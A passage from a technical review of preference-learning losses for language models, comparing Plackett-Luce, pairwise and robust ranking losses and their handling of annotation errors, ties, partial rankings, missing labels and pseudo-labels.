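In the example, a ranking that wrongly promotes C pushes C's score up by 0.91 under Plackett-Luce, while a correct ranking pushes it down by 0.36, so one wrong ranking cancels about 2.5 correct ones. With all pairs, the pushes are 1.61 and 0.39, and one wrong ranking cancels about 4.2 correct ones. But if the annotator instead demotes A, one wrong ranking cancels about 4.6 correct ones under Plackett-Luce and about 4.2 with all pairs.

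These pushes describe one moment in training, but the same pattern holds with unlimited data. Suppose every annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, except for a fixed share who move C to first place. The learned scores put C above B once that share passes 33% with all pairs, or 45% with Plackett-Luce. If those annotators instead move A to last place, A falls below B at 33% with all pairs and at 31% with Plackett-Luce. All of these thresholds are below 50%, so both losses can learn a wrong order even though the majority is right about every pair. This can't happen to a fully ranked set when pairs flip independently at one rate, as in the earlier analysis.

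Keeping only one pair from each ranking is the approach most vulnerable to promotion. In this example, B never comes first, so it never wins a comparison, while C wins whenever someone mistakenly promotes it to first place. Such mistakes, however rare, put C above B. Most of the full rankings put B ahead of C, which is the information needed to correct this, but keeping only one pair discards it.

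LiPO (listwise preference optimization), which Liu, Qin and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to combine pairs with whole rankings. Its main version applies pairwise cross-entropy to all pairs but weights each one by how much swapping the two responses would change a standard measure of search quality. The method came from research on search engines, where the first few results matter most, so the measure counts the top places most and gives more credit for putting much better responses there. The weights don't depend on whether a label is likely to be correct, so a pair that wrongly places a bad response far above a good one can have a large weight.

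### A worst case for each ranking

Wu and colleagues (a different team from the Wu et al. behind Dr. DPO) designed a robust version of the Plackett-Luce loss for unreliable rankings. They assume that the prompts and candidate sets are sound and that only the order of the candidates may be wrong.

The recorded ranking, σ*, corresponds to a probability distribution that gives σ* a probability of 1 and every other ranking 0. The robust loss considers every distribution P over the K! possible rankings whose total-variation distance from this one is at most ρ:

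½ [ |P(σ*) − 1| + Σ P(σ) ] ≤ ρ, with the sum over all rankings other than σ*

The other rankings gain whatever probability σ* loses, so the two terms in the brackets are equal and the distance is 1 − P(σ*). The condition therefore means that the recorded ranking must keep a probability of at least 1 − ρ.

The loss is the highest average Plackett-Luce loss over these distributions. To make the average as high as possible, all the probability that may move should go to the ranking with the largest loss. This splits the robust loss into two parts:

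robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss of the recorded ranking + ρ × largest loss of any ranking

Wu and colleagues prove that the loss is largest when the responses are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, so there is no need to try all K! rankings. The proof uses the formula for swapping neighbours. If a response with score a is directly ahead of one with a lower score b, swapping them raises the loss, because exp(a) + R is larger than exp(b) + R. Repeating such swaps puts any ranking into ascending order and raises the loss each time, so no other ranking can have a larger loss.

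In the example, the ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.72. Swapping A and B raises the loss to 1.53, then swapping A and C raises it to 3.53, and finally swapping B and C raises it to 3.72, the worst case. With ρ = 0.05 and a correct label, the robust loss is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 3.72 = 0.87. If the annotator promoted C to first place, the robust loss is 2.77, compared with an ordinary loss of 2.72.

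The total-variation method of Mandal and colleagues can move a tenth of the dataset's probability to one badly fitted pair. Here the probability can move only between rankings of the same candidate set, so one mislabelled prompt can't dominate training in this way.

### What the extra term does

The ranking with the largest loss is always the reverse of the model's own ranking, regardless of what the annotator recorded. The extra term therefore pushes the scores closer together and cannot detect a wrong label.

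With two responses, the robust loss is ℓ(m) + ρm when the margin m is positive and ℓ(m) when it is negative. This penalty has the same form as the one in *TPO* and the same weakness, which is that a label that contradicts the model keeps its full weight. At ρ = 0.05, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of 2.94.

With three responses, the robust loss can even give a wrong label more influence relative to a correct one. When the annotator wrongly ranks C first, the worst-case ranking also puts C first, so the push on C stays at 0.91. A correct ranking pushes C down by 0.30 under the robust loss, instead of 0.36. If the robust loss helps, it must be because it keeps the model from fitting any one ranking too confidently, including wrong ones.

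When ρ is large, the model has nothing to learn from the rankings. If all three responses get equal scores, every ranking has a loss of log 6, or 1.79, and no other scores have a smaller worst-case loss. Equal scores become optimal for a single ranking once ρ reaches 0.5 for two responses and about 0.59 for four. Wu and colleagues found a matching pattern when they corrupted 40% of the training rankings by swapping near-ties. The Kendall's τ of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 0.268 at ρ = 0 to 0.226 at ρ = 0.3, 0.103 at 0.5 and −0.053 at 1.

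Wu and colleagues also prove that the robust loss is convex for log-linear models, and that the number of samples needed to get within a given distance of its minimum grows with the inverse square of that distance. These results do not show that the scores at the minimum rank the responses correctly.

### Results on corrupted rankings

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. Wu and colleagues corrupted a share of the training rankings by either swapping near-tied responses or promoting a response to first place (top-rank), the two faults described earlier. They compared each model's ranking with clean labels on held-out prompts. DPO, KLDPO and Mandal and colleagues' method, labelled TV-DPO below, used chosen-rejected pairs. The table gives Kendall's τ for the larger model, Qwen3-8B.

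| Corruption of training rankings | DPO | TV-DPO | KLDPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

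Ordinary Plackett-Luce beat DPO in every row, by 0.019 to 0.064. The gap in the last row makes sense because when every recorded favourite is wrong, a chosen-rejected pair contains only the mistake, while the later Plackett-Luce choices still rank the remaining responses correctly. On Qwen3-0.6B, though, Plackett-Luce was clearly ahead only in this extreme case, at 0.119 against 0.036. In the other four rows, it ranged from 0.017 behind DPO to 0.002 ahead.

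The experiment doesn't include training on all pairs, so it can't show whether the larger model benefited from the Plackett-Luce formula or just from using the whole ranking.

Near-tie errors did little damage. Even when every training ranking contained one, Plackett-Luce's τ fell only from 0.362 to 0.322. Wu and colleagues attribute the greater harm from top-rank errors to the early choices, which dominate the likelihood. A simpler reason is that promoting a candidate can reverse several pairs, while a near-tie error here reverses only the two neighbours with the closest quality marks.

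The two robust pairwise methods did better than DPO on clean labels and near-tie errors but worse on top-rank errors, as expected, since they favour pairs with large losses.

The robust Plackett-Luce loss is more sensitive to ρ than the main results suggest. When all rankings were corrupted at the top, ρ = 0.05 raised τ from 0.103 to 0.146, but ρ = 0.10 lowered it to 0.076. On Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0.10 was worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in all five rows. Without clean labels for choosing ρ, someone could easily pick a value that makes results worse.

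### How much of the gain is chance?

Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. Offline training took about an hour per model on eight consumer graphics cards, so they could have repeated at least the main comparisons.

The paper reports some settings twice, once in the main results and once in a sweep over ρ, which allows an accidental check of their consistency. For Qwen3-0.6B on clean labels with ρ = 0.10, the two values of τ are 0.284 and 0.261. This difference of 0.023 between nominally identical settings is larger than the robust loss's gain in most of the conditions with corrupted labels. The test set was also small. The accuracies in this sweep are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 prompts and a standard error of nearly 0.03 for each τ. The standard error of a difference between two models should be somewhat smaller, because both are tested on the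 same prompts.

Even so, the direction of the result is consistent. Wu and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5 models, and across all four models, the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 beat ordinary Plackett-Luce in all 14 conditions with corrupted labels. On clean labels it was behind for all four models, by 0.002 to 0.015. These comparisons share data and perhaps random seeds, so they aren't independent, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. It seems plausible that the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 helps slightly when labels are corrupted and hurts slightly when they are clean. With ρ = 0.10, it was ahead in only 5 of the 14 corrupted conditions.

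### When the model writes its own candidates

In a second experiment, the model being trained wrote K new responses to each prompt, and a fixed reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranked them. The only errors in these rankings were the reward model's own. Wu and colleagues expected larger sets to contain more information but also more ranking errors, since the reward model has to make finer distinctions. GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with the preferred ones in UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

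| Model and ρ | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ρ = 0 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ρ = 0.02 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ρ = 0.05 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0.02 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0.05 | 27.7 | 28.9 |

Without the robust term, ranking four responses was no better than comparing two, and no better than the starting models, whose win rates were 5.9% and 24.6%. The best result for each model used K = 4 with a positive ρ, but K = 2 with the same ρ came within 0.3 points on the small model and 1.2 on the large one, and it needed half as many responses per prompt.

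Nearly all the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate of 25% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the differences between K = 2 and K = 4 are at most 2.3 points. The best ρ also differs between the models, and again there were no repeated runs. The results are compatible with either a modest benefit from longer lists or no benefit.

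Agreement between the trained model's ranking and the reward model's shows a steadier trend. On Qwen3-8B with K = 4, it rose from a τ of 0.218 at ρ = 0 to 0.265 at ρ = 0.10. But the win rate at ρ = 0.10 was only 25.8%, so closer agreement with the reward model did not make GPT-4 prefer the responses.

### A bounded loss for rankings

Haldar and colleagues propose a family of ranking losses, one of which is bounded. The bounded loss passes each response's score through the logistic function, multiplies the result by a fixed weight for the response's place in the ranking, and sums the products. For three responses, the weights from first place to last are proportional to −0.67, −0.11 and 0.78, so training raises the first-place response's score and lowers the last-place response's score.

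The weights add up to zero, and each response takes each place equally often across the six possible rankings, so the losses for those six rankings also add up to zero, whatever the scores are. This extends the symmetric losses for pairs to whole rankings. The developer doesn't need to know ε if every wrong ranking is equally likely, which Chowdhury and colleagues also assumed for their unbiased Plackett-Luce loss. The guarantee doesn't cover the errors Wu and colleagues tested.

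Haldar and colleagues report that models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters ranked responses better and produced better text when trained with this loss than with Plackett-Luce, with error bars from five training seeds. However, they trained on rankings from a reward model and kept only those in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores. This removes near-ties, so the results are little evidence of how well the loss works with unreliable rankings.

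### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks an annotator's comparisons, rather than individual responses, by how strong each preference seems to be. It infers strength from indirect signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons and takes 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. It then applies the Plackett-Luce loss, using the margin of each comparison as its score. The model learns to give faster decisions larger margins, and the artificial item pushes all the margins above zero. With only one comparison, the loss is ordinary pairwise cross-entropy.

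Response times also depend on the annotator and the difficulty of the text. ResponseRank therefore ranks comparisons only within groups where times should be comparable, such as those from one annotator. In simulations with varying annotator speeds, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as pairwise cross-entropy to reach the same performance. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the gain came from the information they carry about preference strength.

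Longer rankings were not always better. Kaufmann and colleagues sometimes split a group into smaller rankings, partly to fit them into training batches, and they note that smaller rankings can be more robust to noisy signals. The demotion problem could explain this. If the phone rings while an annotator is judging an easy pair, her slow answer puts a strong preference in last place. In a ranking of ten comparisons, the Plackett-Luce loss then ranks that preference below nine weaker ones, compared with at most one in a ranking of two. In both cases the artificial item still pushes the margin in the right direction, so the error distorts the strength of the preference more than its direction.

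### When the lower places contain useful information

Lists can help only if the model learns something from the order below first place that it would not learn from pairs. Li and colleagues tested this with 5,383 lists of driving decisions, each with four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. They measured how accurately the trained models ordered the three rejected responses in new lists. Random guessing orders 50% of the pairs of rejected responses correctly.

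| Training | Pairs of rejected responses in the correct order |
|---|---|
| best response against one other | 17–27% |
| all pairs | about 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 3 | about 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 4 | 82–92% |

Training on one pair per list did worse than guessing. A lack of information about the lower places would explain a result near 50%, but not one so far below it. Training could have caused this by mostly pushing down responses that resembled the second-best one, though Li and colleagues do not test this.

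Training on lists showed no advantage on UltraFeedback. Training on pairs slightly improved the order of the rejected responses compared with the untrained model. Crashes can be ranked on a clear scale of severity, but three imperfect chatbot answers may fail in different ways, so their order depends on how the judge weighs those failures. That would make the lower places on UltraFeedback both noisier and harder to learn from, but Li and colleagues did not measure label noise in either dataset or add errors to the lists.

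The gap between the all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses on the driving lists is also hard to interpret. Both should give the model the same order, so the difference would have to come from how they weight it. Part of the gap could be chance, because the study used only one training seed per setting except in its main settings.

Models that ranked responses well did not always write well either. After training on the driving lists with Plackett-Luce, a Llama 2 model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of new lists, but 96% of the text samples it generated were degenerate, mostly repeating a single token. The score was the average log-probability per token, without a reference model. A model trained with standard DPO on UltraFeedback pairs did not collapse in this way. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Wu and colleagues' offline experiment, because Kendall's τ measured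 only how well the trained models ranked existing responses.

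## What should the loss do when some preferences are missing?

A partial ranking is a label that orders only some of the candidates. An annotator produces one by picking only a favourite, or by ranking two responses and ignoring the rest. It is better to add up the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with the label than to guess the missing order. Under the Plackett-Luce model, this sum often reduces to a short formula.

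### Partial rankings with an exact likelihood

In the earlier example, A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the annotator picks only A as the best, six full rankings agree with her label. Their probabilities add up to 0.644, the probability of choosing A first, so the exact loss is the top-choice cross-entropy of 0.440. If she also puts B second, she has made two of the three choices needed for a full ranking, and the loss is the first two terms of the Plackett-Luce sum, 0.440 + 0.408 = 0.848. In general, the loss for a label that ranks the top k of K responses is the sum of the first k terms. Each denominator still includes the responses she left unranked, because she could have chosen them.

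The formula is different if she only ever compared A with C. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the Plackett-Luce model as a race. Each response gets a random finishing time, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean exp(−s), and the order of finish is the ranking. Taking B and D out of the race doesn't change whether A finishes before C, so the likelihood for a subset is the Plackett-Luce formula applied to that subset alone. For A and C, the loss is pairwise cross-entropy at a margin of 2, or 0.127. This formula holds only if nobody chose the subset by looking at the outcome.

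The likelihood of some partial rankings has no short formula. If the annotator only marks D as the worst, the likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of the six rankings that put D last, which is 0.70. Multiplying the probabilities that A, B and C each beat D gives 0.61, which is wrong because the three results are not independent. With nine responses the sum has 40,320 terms, so developers often split such labels into pairs despite the error.

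### Which pairs can a developer take from a ranking?

Researchers call this splitting "rank breaking". Whether it recovers the right scores depends on which pairs the developer keeps. Suppose A, B and C have preference weights (the exponentials of their scores) of 4, 2 and 1, and the annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. A then finishes ahead of B in 66.7% of rankings, so using all pairs recovers the true 2:1 ratio of their weights.

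If the developer keeps only comparisons between neighbours in each ranking, A beats B in the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B, which make up 47.6% of the total. B beats A in B, A, C and C, B, A, which make up 27.6%. The ratio of wins falls to 1.72:1 because A loses its win from A, C, B, which is more than three times as common as B, C, A, the ranking where B loses its win. The fitted ratio is lower still, at 1.66:1, because no single set of scores matches the win ratios of all three pairs.

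The table gives the ratios that pairwise cross-entropy learns from unlimited rankings.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A to B (true ratio 2) | B to C (true ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| first place against every other response | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| neighbours only | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| every other response against last place | 2.73 | 2.13 |
| first place against last place | 3.33 | 2.40 |

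Khetan and Oh report that Azari Soufiani and colleagues found the exact condition for recovering the true scores. If a method compares the response in a given place with any lower-ranked response, it must compare that response with all the lower-ranked ones and weight the comparisons equally. Only the first two rows of the table meet this condition. Comparing the favourite with one other response picked at random also works, because every lower place is equally likely to be picked.

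Comparing first place with last place is common in practice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of the Qwen2 models used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses for DPO. If human rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, this choice exaggerates the gaps between responses. A reward model's rankings may contain a different kind of error, so the figures in the table don't directly apply to them.

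A developer can avoid the problem by choosing pairs before looking at the ranking. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) splits the candidates into non-overlapping pairs, for example A with B and C with D. These comparisons are independent under the Plackett-Luce model, but the split discards four of the six possible pairs.

For partial rankings, the condition can rule out a lot of data. It allows no pairs from a label that only flags the worst response. Khetan and Oh warn in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) that using every pair from a partial order can leave an error that more data can't remove, while keeping only the permitted pairs can discard so many that accuracy suffers. The biased estimate may even be better when there are few rankings. In their simulations, estimates from randomly chosen pairs never converged to the truth, but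 they could have smaller errors in that case because they varied less.

Khetan and Oh also worked out how to weight the permitted pairs. A response in place p is paired with the K − p responses below it, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(K − p). Each of the annotator's choices then has the same total weight, as in the Plackett-Luce loss. They ran simulations where people ranked only their top few items. The pairwise loss with these weights was as accurate as the exact likelihood, and more accurate than the pairwise loss with equal weights.

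### How much does the full likelihood gain over pairs?

For complete rankings, both the Plackett-Luce loss and pairwise cross-entropy over all pairs recover the true scores, but they may need different amounts of data. For rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that both estimates converge and that the Plackett-Luce estimate has the smaller variance once there are many rankings. The all-pairs estimate is less precise because its loss treats pairs from one ranking as if they were independent.

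The error bounds in the same paper seem to favour pairs, since only the bound for the Plackett-Luce estimate grows with K². Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to a loose proof.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage, but it can be calculated from the variance formulas. For responses of equal quality, the all-pairs loss needs about 4% more rankings to match Plackett-Luce's precision when K = 3, 6% more when K = 4 and 14% more when K = 9. With preference weights of 4, 2 and 1, it needs between 1% and 8% more, depending on which gap is being estimated. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) also proves similar error bounds for the two methods on complete rankings. For sets of four, precision is therefore a weak reason to prefer Plackett-Luce, and the difference in how misplaced responses affect the two losses probably matters more.

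### Ties

A tie is also informative, because it suggests that the two responses are close in quality, but most developers discard ties. The InstructGPT researchers dropped them, and according to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO. A developer could instead count each tie as half a win for each response, which gives the loss ½ ℓ(m) + ½ ℓ(−m). This loss is lowest when the margin m is zero.

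Alternatively, the model can give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is smaller than a threshold α. The probability that A wins is then σ(m − α), the probability that B wins is σ(−m − α), and a tie takes what remains. Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970:

P(A wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(−m) + 2ν exp(−m/2)]

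P(tie) = 2ν exp(−m/2) × P(A wins)

where ν sets how common ties are. Davidson's formula keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at exp(m), as in the Bradley-Terry model, while Rao and Kupper's does not.

This difference determines whether dropping ties does harm. The table shows the gap that pairwise cross-entropy learns from unlimited labels, with α = log 3 and ν = 1 so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

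| How people declare ties | Treatment | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | True gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | drop | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Davidson | split | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Rao-Kupper | drop | 1.47 | 2.80 | 5.05 |
| Rao-Kupper | split | 0.77 | 1.61 | 3.51 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties only wastes data. Under Rao and Kupper's, it makes people look more decisive than they are.

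Chen and colleagues put both formulas into DPO, which gives DPO-RK and DPO-D. A win raises the margin, and a tie pushes it back towards zero. With the values of α and ν above, which the researchers also chose, a tie at a margin of 2 pushes back with a weight of 0.67 in DPO-RK and 0.23 in DPO-D.

With ν = 1, DPO-D has the same training objective as ordinary DPO with half the β and a soft label of 0.5 for tied pairs, up to a factor of two and a constant. The denominator in Davidson's formula becomes [1 + exp(−m/2)]², so A wins with probability σ(m/2)² and a tie has probability 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2). These are the probabilities we would get if two people voted independently, each with half the margin, and a tie meant that they disagreed.

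Chen and colleagues created the ties in their experiments artificially. For Chinese-English translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. When plain DPO trained on the tied pairs as if they were ordinary wins, the translations were worse than with clear pairs alone, and the model stayed closer to the reference model. Summarization, where ties made up about 15% of the pairs, showed the same pattern more weakly.

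With DPO-RK and DPO-D, adding ties kept the model closer to the reference without reducing quality. The benefit is modest, since a developer can also limit drift by raising β. The experiments also provide little evidence about real ties between human judgments, because the closest two of 32 translations may be nearly the same sentence.

### Unlabelled candidates are not losers

If an annotator read four responses and picked A, she preferred A to the other three. If she saw only three of them, we don't know whether she would have preferred A to the fourth, and including the fourth in the loss's denominator creates a false negative whenever it is at least as good as A. A dataset therefore has to record which responses each annotator saw.

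<br>

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to follow detailed instructions. Each comparison uses one response that meets every requirement and several deliberately written for altered instructions, in which a requirement such as an encouraging tone is missing or inverted. The loss is top-choice cross-entropy with DPO's scores. It fits this data because the responses to altered instructions probably are worse.

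Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a bigger risk in *MoPLEx*, which aims to separate groups of annotators with different tastes. This requires longer rankings than most datasets contain, so they generate extra responses with a base model that has had no preference training and place them, unordered, below all the ranked ones. When they scored the extra responses with a ranking model, over 81% scored below the existing responses and none reached the top two places, so up to 19% may be false negatives, though mild ones. Tripling the length of the rankings improved performance by 4.6%, which suggests that some false negatives are tolerable when most of the added responses really are worse.

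Softmax losses are sensitive to the remaining false negatives because they push each losing response down in proportion to the exponential of its score. Suppose the annotator chose A from A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the developer adds an unlabelled response that is better than A and scores 4. The next table shows how the downward push is divided among the three supposed losers. In the last two rows, the loss compares A with each loser separately.

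| Loss | Unlabelled response | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| top-choice cross-entropy | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| pairwise cross-entropy | 69% | 21% | 9% |
| sigmoid loss | 26% | 48% | 26% |

Top-choice cross-entropy puts almost all of its training signal into lowering the score of the best response. *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on recommender systems and describes a loss called PSL that replaces the exponential with a bounded function for this reason. The concentration is useful, though, when a high-scoring loser really is bad, because the model then corrects its worst mistake first.

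### Pairs that annotators skip because they are hard

Missing labels can be harmless or misleading, depending on why they are missing. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of data missing at random, under which the chance of collecting a label depends only on what the developer can already observe, such as the prompt and the two responses, and not on the preference itself. A developer who labels every pair of long responses but only half of the short ones meets this definition. Her selection doesn't bias the labels within either group, and she can give labels on short responses double weight to restore the balance between the groups.

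This condition fails when annotators skip pairs they can't decide on, because whether a label exists then depends on what it would have been. Rao and Kupper's model describes this behaviour if we read "tie" as "skip". With a true margin of 1 and α = log 3, annotators skip 42% of the judgments. Of the remaining labels, 81% favour the better response, compared with 73% if everyone had to answer. A model trained on the remaining labels learns a margin of 1.47 instead of 1.

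Agreement between annotators also rises, from 61% to 70%, so the dataset looks cleaner even though no annotator has become more accurate. Keeping only answers such as "much better" has the same effect with a higher threshold. As the threshold rises, the learned gap approaches twice the true gap.

Skipping therefore stretches reward gaps, whereas random reversals shrink them. The two effects can partly cancel out, but the resulting gaps can still be wrong because neither effect changes all gaps by the same factor. Errors are most likely when the rules for skipping differ across a dataset. If annotators can skip pairs that differ in politeness but must answer those that differ in accuracy, the reward model will overvalue politeness. Recording skips and treating them as ties in the Rao-Kupper loss would correct this if annotators skip for the reason that loss assumes.

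Labels missing at random can still cause problems if some responses have very few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which choosing the one with the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large the dataset is. This happens because a rarely compared response can get the highest score by luck. They fix this by subtracting more from the estimated value of responses with fewer comparisons, which makes the lost reward shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

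### Pseudo-labels for unlabelled responses

Unlabelled responses are cheap to collect, so some researchers let the model label them. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small set of labelled pairs and a large set of single responses. Its method, SSPO, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. It uses the labelled pairs to estimate how winning and losing scores are distributed, then finds the threshold δ that separates the two groups with the fewest mistakes. SSPO gives an unlabelled response with score s the pseudo-label "winning" if s is above δ and "losing" if it is below. It then trains as if the response had won or lost against an imaginary response with score δ, so the loss is ℓ(s − δ) for a winning response and ℓ(δ − s) for a losing one.

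Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating all the winners from all the losers exists with high probability, but their proof assumes the two groups' scores are already far apart. With 611 labelled pairs and normally distributed scores of equal spread, the two averages must be about nine standard deviations apart for the proof to guarantee a threshold with 95% probability. Real scores overlap much more than that, as their plots from early in training show.

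In the main experiment, SSPO used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113 pairs) and 20,786 unlabelled responses from UltraChat, a set of example conversations. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and labelled data | DPO | Best other method | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 1% | 17.0 | 18.2 | 26.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 10% | 18.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 1% | 12.1 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
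| Llama 3 8B, 10% | 13.0 | 16.7 | 20.7 |

The gains on Mistral are large, but they may not come from the pseudo-labels, because the main comparison has no baseline that simply fine-tunes on the same UltraChat responses. In one of the paper's examples, SSPO's answer about sewing on a button has the same step-by-step format as a similar UltraChat response. The model could also have learned that format from ordinary fine-tuning.

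A smaller test with artificial data is weak evidence of resistance to wrong labels. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. With half the labels reversed, SSPO reached an accuracy of 75.7% from ten pairs, while DPO reached 57.1%. But labels with 50% reversals carry no information, so SSPO's accuracy must have come from something else, perhaps a bias the model already had. With 100 such pairs, its accuracy fell to 56.3%.

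### Comparing scores across prompts

A single threshold also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which a pairwise loss doesn't ensure. In an example from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. PerSPL adds a small penalty on the square of each labelled pair's average score, which pulls the scores in both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

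PerSPL trains reward models for individual users, so the same response can get different pseudo-labels for different people. For each user, it fits a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that the response belongs to the preferred side of a pair. It labels only responses for which this probability is clearly high or low. It then trains a new model from scratch on the real and pseudo-labels, and repeats the process.

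The researchers tested the penalty and the pseudo-labels separately on two datasets, each with two settings. For users in the training data, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty and lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without it. For new users, the gain from pseudo-labels with the penalty was at most 0.6 points. Pseudo-labels helped more when 20% of the real labels were reversed, raising accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. Accuracy was only 82.2% when all the unlabelled responses came from language models that had written none of the labelled ones.

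### How a wrong pseudo-label feeds back

A human error doesn't depend on the model, so other people's labels can correct it. A pseudo-label repeats what the model already believes. In SSPO, the label depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls, so the loss on an unlabelled response is

log(1 + exp(−|s − δ|))

This loss falls as the score moves away from the threshold in either direction. Suppose the threshold δ is 1 and a long, unhelpful response scores 1.2. Its pseudo-label is "winning", so training pushes its score up with a weight of 0.45. The scores of other long responses also rise because the same model parameters produce them, and some cross the threshold and become "winning" too. This loss therefore turns uncertain preferences into confident ones, whereas the penalty in DPO-PRO pulls them towards indifference.

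Only the labelled pairs can stop this feedback. SSPO begins with all the weight on them and gradually reduces it to their share of the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses, that share is about 3%, so the pseudo-labels carry most of the weight late in training. Lee and colleagues argue that the scores have separated by then, but the feedback would also separate the scores if the pseudo-labels were wrong.

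PerSPL has stronger safeguards. Real labels keep 60% to 80% of the weight in the main experiments, and each new model starts without the old one's scores, though it still trains on the old one's pseudo-labels. PerSPL uses a curve to decide which responses are clear enough to label, and its weakness is that it fits this curve to the same pairs that trained the model. If the model has memorized those pairs, including the mislabelled ones, and the penalty has centred their scores, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and nearly every unlabelled response counts as clear enough to label.

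## How should the loss treat candidate sets of different sizes?

Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time. With data like this, the loss formula determines how much a ranking of nine counts compared with a ranking of four, even if the developer hasn't deliberately chosen that weighting.

When all scores are equal, as they are at the start of DPO training, every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Four responses form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so the summed pairwise loss is six times as large for the bigger set. For K responses, the Plackett-Luce loss is log K!, because all K! rankings are equally likely, and the top-choice cross-entropy is log K. Of these losses, only the pairwise loss averaged over pairs is the same for both set sizes.

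Training follows the gradient, so the total push, which is the sum of the absolute values of the loss's derivatives with respect to the K scores, measures influence better. The last column of the table shows how much of the push comes from sets of nine if the dataset has equal numbers of both sizes.

| Loss, all scores equal | Loss, K = 4 | Loss, K = 9 | Total push, K = 4 | Total push, K = 9 | Share from sets of nine |
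|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise, summed | 4.16 | 24.95 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 83% |
| Plackett-Luce | 3.18 | 12.80 | 2.33 | 5.97 | 72% |
| top-choice | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 54% |
| pairwise, averaged | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 45% |

Averaging gives the larger set a slightly weaker gradient than the smaller one, because a response in the middle of a ranking wins some pairs and loses others, and the gradients from those pairs cancel.

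Code can easily implement the first row by accident. If it takes one mean over all the pairs in a batch, every pair gets the same weight, so a set of nine counts six times as much as a set of four. When a batch contains several prompts, the code has to average within each prompt before averaging across prompts, although Lambert suggests that putting all of a prompt's pairs in one batch balances them automatically. *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021), a review, describes the same problem in search, where pairwise training magnifies any imbalance in how many labels each query has.

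### Equal weight per prompt, per pair or per decision

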